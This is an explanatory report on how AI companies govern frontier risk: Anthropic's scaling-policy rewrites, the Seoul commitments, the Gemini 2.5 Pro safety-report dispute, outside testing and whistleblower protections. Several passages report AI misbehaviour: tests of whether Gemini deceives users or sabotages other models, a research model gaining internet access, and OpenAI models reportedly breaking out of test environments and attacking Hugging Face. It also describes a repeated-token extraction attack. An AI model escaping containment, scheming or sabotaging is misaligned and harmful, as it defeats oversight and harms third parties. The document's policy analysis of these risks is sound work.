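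In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls the general idea a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to seem a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also pulling its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence.

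At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signers included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. On paper, this turned the pause commitment from one company's policy into an industry promise. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for ignoring them.

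Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had frameworks by early 2026. That makes 12, so at least four of the 16 original signatories still had no framework, which was the most basic thing they had promised. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, an outside scorecard, records which companies have kept the agreement, and SaferAI rates the quality of their frameworks.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

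Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job, gives the fullest account of how it worked in practice. He led the rewrite that dropped the commitment to pause, so he has an interest in showing that the old version needed replacing, but he reports successes as well as failures.

Karnofsky is most positive about the policy's effect on protection against jailbreaks. The classifiers that guard against them cost money to run, sometimes block innocent questions, and have to work on other companies' platforms that offer Anthropic's models. This required cooperation between many busy teams, whose members disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy made resistance to jailbreaks an official goal and put a senior employee in charge of it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very much like the policy,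 though he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort. The company's published report on its safeguards also helped. When staff wanted to change a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

The results for security were more mixed. The policy led the company to concentrate on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its network, which makes very large files hard to steal. Karnofsky considers this a fairly good bet, but worries that it took effort away from many duller precautions. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some believed ASL-3 required stopping even expert colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

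Karnofsky thinks the policy created bad incentives at the higher thresholds. People generally understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to provide it within about two years without pausing development or slowing it drastically. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

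Anthropic's announcements from the time support this account. One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it didn't consider the threshold crossed. Two weeks after the announcement, it abolished the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the policy rewrite for a year, so Opus 4.6 probably didn't cause the change.

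Anthropic's routine compliance was decent. Its review of the policy's first year found that it had completed one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. This is more serious because weak testing can miss an ability that should trigger stronger safeguards, though Anthropic judged that there was little risk this had happened.

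### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Besides competition, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to convince others that a threshold mattered. American politicians had become less interested in regulating AI. And Anthropic might later need some safeguards that no company could implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible".

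| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are missing** | Pause training and release | No general promise to pause |
| **Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons** | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| **Protecting weights from state-backed thieves** | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **Automated AI research** | Written case for safety once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold, and a written case is only a recommendation for the industry |
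| **Future safety work** | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Public roadmap of goals that are not binding |
| **Reporting** | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Overall Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

The new policy didn't weaken any existing safeguard. Williams and Freund reacted badly to it at first, mostly because of the pause, but viewed it more favorably after studying it. They particularly liked the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it decided to go ahead with a model. No other leading company did this in a structured way.

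The roadmap is harder to judge. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, launching some ambitious security research and writing an internal report about data retention, but both are much easier than making the weights safe from a foreign intelligence agency.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still requires the company to delay a model in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must wait until its own are at least as good. The policy requires no delay if several companies are close in capability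 and one of them is careless, which may be the most likely case.

The threshold for automated research therefore matters a lot. One way for a model to cross it is to double the speed of AI progress. Version 3.1 gives the example of a normal year in which companies use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, making training 9 times as effective. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

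In July, version 3.4 narrowed this threshold. Version 3.1 compared actual progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. On a plain reading, progress at its usual speed could have counted as crossing the threshold if it would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Under version 3.4 it does not. Anthropic explained that it wanted to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration, not progress at a constant speed. But the same threshold determines when the company must delay a model, and it is one of the two conditions that make outside review of a Risk Report compulsory, so the change makes compulsory delays and reviews less likely.

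### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some employees had promoted the policy in similar terms. In October 2023, an Anthropic researcher's post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. Readers who believed these statements had good reason to feel misled in February 2026. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

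Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was always conditional. The original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went much further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out, so many people probably never read it.

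The escape clause only partly answers the charge, because Anthropic never used it. In version 3.1, Anthropic describes the danger as one developer pausing while others press on without strong safeguards, and acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the promise openly, before it had declared any model dangerous enough to require a pause, and its policy had always allowed revisions. So it is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it starts to look burdensome.

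Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky thinks this would have gone badly, because nobody would have been alarmed and other companies would have learned that they could drop their commitments without consequences. Williams and Freund say the clause would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the risk, even when it was adding a lot. They prefer an honest change of policy to a commitment that a company won't follow.

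The other part of the defence is that a lone pause wouldn't help. Karnofsky expects that it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He also doubts that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would welcome a deal to show restraint, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a rival's example won't persuade those companies to hold back, and only governments can get them to do so.

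Williams and Freund think that even a pause by a single company would have had some value as a signal. People would be more likely to believe a company that gave up revenue because it considered its own model too dangerous than one that called its model too dangerous in a Risk Report and released it anyway.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown, and research would resume only if the talks failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

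Many people who build these models seem to want a way to slow down that doesn't require one company to act alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that research.

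### Escape clauses at other companies

OpenAI loosened its terms well before Anthropic did. The April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. METR's version called for a much more uncomfortable announcement, that the company's own work was no longer safe.

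Google DeepMind's framework presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, on the grounds that one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them too. Anthropic adopted a similar position in 2026.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything like Risk Reports in return. This could still happen, but Anthropic can't be blamed for all of the loosening, since OpenAI's clause came ten months earlier.

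### The slowdowns of 2026

On 18 August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

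In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend) and better protect its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees would move from making models more capable to working on safety.

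No framework seems to have required any of this. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident, whereas the frameworks were built around tests that show a model crossing a threshold. Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and he presented it as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in the two situations involving a highly capable model, and he cited neither. The policy also lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should, a point Anthropic added in April after readers found the February text unclear.

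This partly supports Karnofsky's view, since Anthropic slowed down without a binding promise and could choose a moment when it thought the time would be useful. But it also weakens his argument against one company pausing alone. Anthropic gave up six weeks with no guarantee that anyone else would do the same, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

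The delay in training may bring little benefit. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

Another of Anthropic's measures, which could matter more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei has proposed for the industry, would delay it by about four months. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new model. It is still limited, because researchers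 can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures rest on one group's assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development, so they are better as a rough guide to the size of the delay than as forecasts.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was appalled by the 14 days. He compared the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's offer was like slowing down to 85.

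Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to move its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would probably expose it. Independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and they might be able to tell outsiders whether a pause is real if the company lets them.

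Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to leaving these decisions to Amodei. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in this position can choose a slowdown that does little harm to its business. Such a slowdown may still be useful, but the company's freedom to choose it is a reason to want somebody else to decide how long it lasts.

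### The chemical industry's experiment

Chemical companies have tried something similar for much longer. In 1984, gas leaking from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on things like preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The association had no real way to punish members that ignored the codes.

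In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They compared its members with other chemical companies, using official records of toxic emissions from thousands of American plants from the late 1980s to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. Members tended to be dirtier to begin with, and King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made them improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than the other companies. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join to improve their reputation and change very little.

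The companies had not joined at random, so some other difference between the two groups might explain part of the result. AI also differs from the chemical industry in ways that could make voluntary promises work better or worse. A careless chemical company could go unnoticed among more than a hundred other members, while journalists and safety groups read each of the dozen AI frameworks closely. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks suggests that a specific promise can change what a company does, at least when the company has the means to keep it. But every AI company can rewrite its own framework, whereas a member of Responsible Care could not rewrite the industry's codes by itself.

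King and Lenox could make their comparison only because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. There are no comparable figures for the risks AI companies take, so nobody can yet run the same test on safety frameworks.

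## Reports on new models and testing by outsiders: the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

AI companies publish nothing like the chemical industry's emissions records. The nearest thing is a new model's system card, which the company writes itself.

The practice began as a way to deal with bias. In 2018 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model should come with a short "model card", and presented the idea at a conference in 2019. The group included Timnit Gebru, who later objected to the pause letter. The card would describe what the model was for, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. A buyer of face-recognition software, for example, could check whether it made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Frontier companies later added tests for catastrophic risk.

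### What safety groups want to read

A useful card has to show which dangerous abilities the company tested. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; AI research; and the ability to deceive people and get around their oversight. For each area, Google defines a capability threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level".

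Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried, because a model can look safe when testers make little effort. Suppose a model completes a hacking task once in 20 attempts on average. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the task is too hard for it. With 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and with 50 attempts it is about 92 per cent. Google made 10 to 50 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted a single success as a pass, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family of models. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early. STREAM, the reporting standard that METR staff helped write, calls for companies to provide this kind of information.

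The groups also want to know which outsiders tested the model, when they tested it, and what the company decided as a result. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if nobody changes the safeguards or the release date.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins".

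| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What the public learned about dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental" | Nothing |
| 16 April | Published a short model card | Google had run tests, but gave no results |
| 28 April | Expanded the card to 17 pages | Test results, and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | Updated the card for a newer version | Results of some repeated hacking tests |
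| June | Published the technical report | Summaries of what the outside testers found |
| August | Answered questions from TIME | Names of some testers, and when the British government's testers got the model |

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an experimental release. According to TIME, Doshi said that Google limits such releases and uses them to collect feedback before the full launch. But a few days earlier Google had released the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) noted that Google was among the first to propose model cards.

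The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), mostly reported the model's scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Its safety figures compared how often the model and an older one broke Google's content rules. In text conversations, for example, the new model broke them 3.6 percentage points less often. Google said it had run tests under its safety framework, but gave no results and promised a report on dangerous abilities "soon". The card did not mention outside testers.

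Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model card "meager". He said the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

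A small edit gives Bankston's suspicion some support. In the April card, Google listed the framework tests among the evaluations it said it had done "prior to release". By 9 May, it had dropped those words and moved the framework tests to their own section. The May card also covered a second version of the model, so the changes may have been ordinary editing.

Google had an argument for releasing the model without a full new round of tests. It sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous. This method depends on abilities improving gradually. It held up this time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did reach the alert threshold for helping with serious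 cyberattacks, though not the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. It first published results from its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after the public began using the model.

### The protest and the letter

PauseAI took up the case with a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office, which PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls the group's biggest yet. Its volunteers also emailed their members of parliament to ask them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed when it was published on 29 August, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.

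The letter accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked the company to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models
- state, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and exactly when

The letter was not entirely fair. It complained of a minimal model card but did not mention the much longer documents that Google had published between late April and June. Google was also far from the only offender. TIME noted that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card, and that xAI had still published nothing on Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI also declined to write a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".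 Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London, which makes sense for a campaign that relies on British politicians.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" by organisations including the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that the outside experts had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its release. Google had left journalists' questions about government testing unanswered since April, so the campaign probably prompted these answers. The answers also made Google look worse, because governments set up such institutes largely to find problems before the public gets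 a model.

### Did Google break its pledge?

Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Their wording (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) supports some of the charges much better than others.

The weakest charge against Google is that its report was late. Signers promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, but the text sets no deadline. Most people would expect the report at about the time of release, when they are deciding whether to use the model, but Google can still say that it did what the text literally required.

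Google had made an earlier pledge, at the White House in July 2023, that was more specific about what reports should contain. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the pledge's requirement that reports on major new models include tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The first card fell well short of this requirement, but the version of 28 April came much closer.

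The letter also said that Google had promised to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate". This combines two sentences of the Seoul text. In one, companies promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. The other says that they "should also consider" the results of outside tests as appropriate, but doesn't require those results before release. The outsiders it mentions include a company's "home government", which for Google is the American one. So Google never promised to give the British institute early access, although it had shared previous Gemini models with the institute. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of this paragraph of the Seoul text.

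PauseAI's case is strongest on paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. Google did not mention outsiders in its first model card. It did in later documents, but it did not reveal whether any government was involved, and it avoided the question when Fortune asked directly. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or give away trade secrets, but this exception covers only paragraphs I to VI, so commercial secrecy is a poor excuse here.

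Calling the model experimental is also a weak defence. The pledge does not exempt experimental models, and a product open to hundreds of millions of people is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word. It is fair to conclude that Google failed to comply with paragraph VIII from at least early April, when it did not answer Fortune's question, until late August. It probably didn't break the rest of the pledge, mainly because the wording was so loose.

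### The terms on which outsiders test

Google's technical report describes in fair detail what the company allowed its outside testers to do. METR's 2026 assessment of four AI companies shows that companies can give testers much better terms.

| | Google's outside testers, 2025 | METR's assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The model through a public Google service, with safety filters they could turn off | The companies' best internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored them |
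| **Time** | Some weeks with a May version, after the first public release | February to March 2026, not tied to a release |
| **Payment** | Google paid for their time | No fees, but free use of models |
| **Confidentiality** | Google did not name them | Companies could ask for redactions |
| **Publication** | Google summarised their findings | METR published its own report, but any company could have withdrawn silently |

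Access determines what a tester can rule out. Google's testers had black-box access to the model, so they could give it tasks and read its answers but not look inside it. A model that fails a task under these conditions may be unable to do it, or may have refused or held back. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, which makes it easier to tell these cases apart as long as the reasoning accurately reflects why the model acted as it did. But METR's conclusions about rogue deployments also depend on what the companies told it about their own monitoring.

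Test results can go out of date because models keep changing. The outside results in Google's technical report are for the 6 May version, labelled 05-06, and nobody in the programme tested the final one. In Google's own tests, the May version solved 4 of the 12 hardest problems on one hacking benchmark, and a June version solved 6. The difference could be due to chance or to more attempts, but it shows why a reassuring result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next. METR's findings are limited in the same way, because they describe the models that companies were using early in 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview came out in April.

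Paying outside testers is less of a problem than it looks if the fee doesn't depend on the result, but testers who want to be hired again have a reason to soften their criticism.

Confidentiality makes it hard for readers to judge the testers. This mattered more than usual with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google ran no open-ended tests on chemical weapons itself and left those to outsiders. The public therefore had to rely on unnamed testers to assess one of the most serious risks. METR published its report under its own name, but readers have to take its word that the redacted text wouldn't change the conclusion.

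The right of outside testers to publish their own findings may matter most. One outside group tested whether Gemini would deceive its users or sabotage other models. The group was probably Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests and which Google later named. Google said only that the model had "a similar scheming capability to other models evaluated". It gave no figures and did not name the other models, so readers learned almost nothing they could check. METR wrote its own conclusions, which is a big improvement even though the companies could have withdrawn.

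### Researchers without an invitation

Companies choose which outsiders to invite to test their models. Anyone else has to open an ordinary account and accept the terms of use, which usually forbid some requests a safety researcher needs to try, such as asking for help with a weapon. The company's monitoring software can't distinguish these requests from a criminal's, so the company may close the account. The researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

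In 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues proposed a safe harbour to solve this problem. Companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Companies would also agree not to close these people's accounts, since researchers can't test a model without access to it. It is hard to tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers, so one suggestion was to let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants.

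Longpre and others followed this up in 2025 by proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at every company to receive the reports, and a way to pass each one on to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. Software companies have worked like this for years. AI developers need such a system at least as much, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. In 2023, for example, researchers found that filling a chatbot's input with one repeated word or symbol could make it output text from its training data. When Google tried this on its Gemini 2.5 models, they stopped responding normally about 59 per cent of the time, although only about 0.2 per cent of the resulting text matched the training data.

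Companies have responded unevenly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 disclosure criteria, one of which is whether a company publishes its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. IBM met this criterion and the six others on monitoring models after release, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none of the seven. OpenAI got credit for a public programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its model, and Anthropic did not. Five companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, published a way for outside researchers to get free credits, which helps with the cost of testing but not with the legal risk. Longpre is a co-author of the index, so the index partly measures whether companies have adopted an idea from its own team. A company can also earn the safe harbour point by publishing its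 policy without promising not to sue.

### Is disclosure improving?

The index is the best regular evidence on this question. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. Its criteria, worth one point each, range from training data and energy use to risk tests and whistleblower protection. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

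The large fall in the average score is hard to interpret because the team rewrote the test. Only 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The set of companies changed too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney scored for the first time. Stanford University (2025) mentions the new criteria in its summary, but the two averages are misleading on their own. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, and it is impossible to say how much of this came from greater secrecy and how much from harder criteria.

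Other evidence in the index, which doesn't depend on the scoring, suggests that some companies did become less open. In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports on themselves for the team, but in 2025 only 7 of the 23 it approached agreed to. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company with one of the highest scores, published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

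On the reports that safety groups care about most, the 2025 results were poor:

- Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time of release.
- Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks. These were the same four and Amazon.
- Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

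The team judged Google on Gemini 2.5, and Google is in none of the three groups of companies that did well on risk.

However, a high score doesn't show that a company handles catastrophic risk well. IBM came first with 95 points for Granite 3.3, and it estimated the total cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, which is tiny by the standards of the leading companies. A company can be open more easily about a model that can't do much harm. The index also gives a point for publishing the code and prompts behind a company's risk tests. This is a good idea for tests of bias, but publishing tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons could give an attacker a list of useful questions, so a careful company may be right to forgo that point.

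Published information can also be hard to find. For six companies that didn't write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On an average of 13 criteria per company, the agent found information the researchers had missed, and on 8 it missed information they had found. If expert researchers overlook that much, ordinary readers and politicians will overlook more.

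### Why companies hold back

Some secrecy protects the public. A detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test might help someone get past its safeguards, and a description of the security around its weights might help a thief. The Seoul text allows for this, and critics should too. But security explains very little of what went wrong with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google eventually published its test results and named some of its testers, apparently without doing any harm.

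Trade secrets are a better explanation for companies' silence about how they build their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. They also suggest that disclosing a model's risks could expose a company to claims from customers who are later harmed, while impressive test scores help sell the product. This would explain why 12 companies reported on abilities and only four on risks. Competition seems to keep the biggest companies out of the lowest ranks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

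Google's hurry to release the model probably explains most of the Gemini case. Google said at the time that it wanted the model in people's hands "asap", and a good safety report takes weeks to write. Demanding the report on the day of release could backfire if staff rush the tests or drop more useful safety work to finish it. Release day is also a rather arbitrary deadline, since a company's own staff may have been using the model for months beforehand. But the parliamentarians had asked only for a fixed timetable, and Google could have promised to publish its results within five weeks of every release without working any faster than it did.

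## Protection for employees who raise concerns: the Right to Warn and the campaign to publish policies

Employees see much more of an AI company's work than system cards and outside tests show, since those cover only what the company lets people see. They know which test results the company left out of its report, and they can tell whether managers followed the safety framework. If a dangerous model never leaves the company, employees may be the only people who know about it.

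Two OpenAI employees, for example, emailed top executives because they thought nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

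### Why ordinary whistleblower law often fails

Employees whose managers ignore their concerns can go to a regulator, a politician or a journalist, but they may lose their jobs for it. The United States has no single law that protects them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal law that protects warnings about public danger covers only government employees. Federal protections for private-sector employees generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. Testing a model that might escape is not in itself illegal, so an employee who warns about it may have no protection.

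The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report a problem only to their employer and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Yet about three quarters of the whistleblowers the SEC had paid rewards to by 2021 had first raised the matter with their employer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

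Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also barred people from telling anyone they had signed it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees who stayed quiet had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

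Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, the company removed the policy. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. A few months later it published its whistleblowing policy, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts.

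Bad publicity achieved what the law could not, but it worked because one person was willing to risk losing a fortune, which few employees will do.

### The four demands of the Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which fits their complaint that staff feared retaliation. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

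The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

| Demand | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away equity | Largely met at OpenAI, less clearly elsewhere |
| Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: anonymous channels exist, but the expert body is missing |
| Let staff raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets | Not met |
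| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met in the United States |

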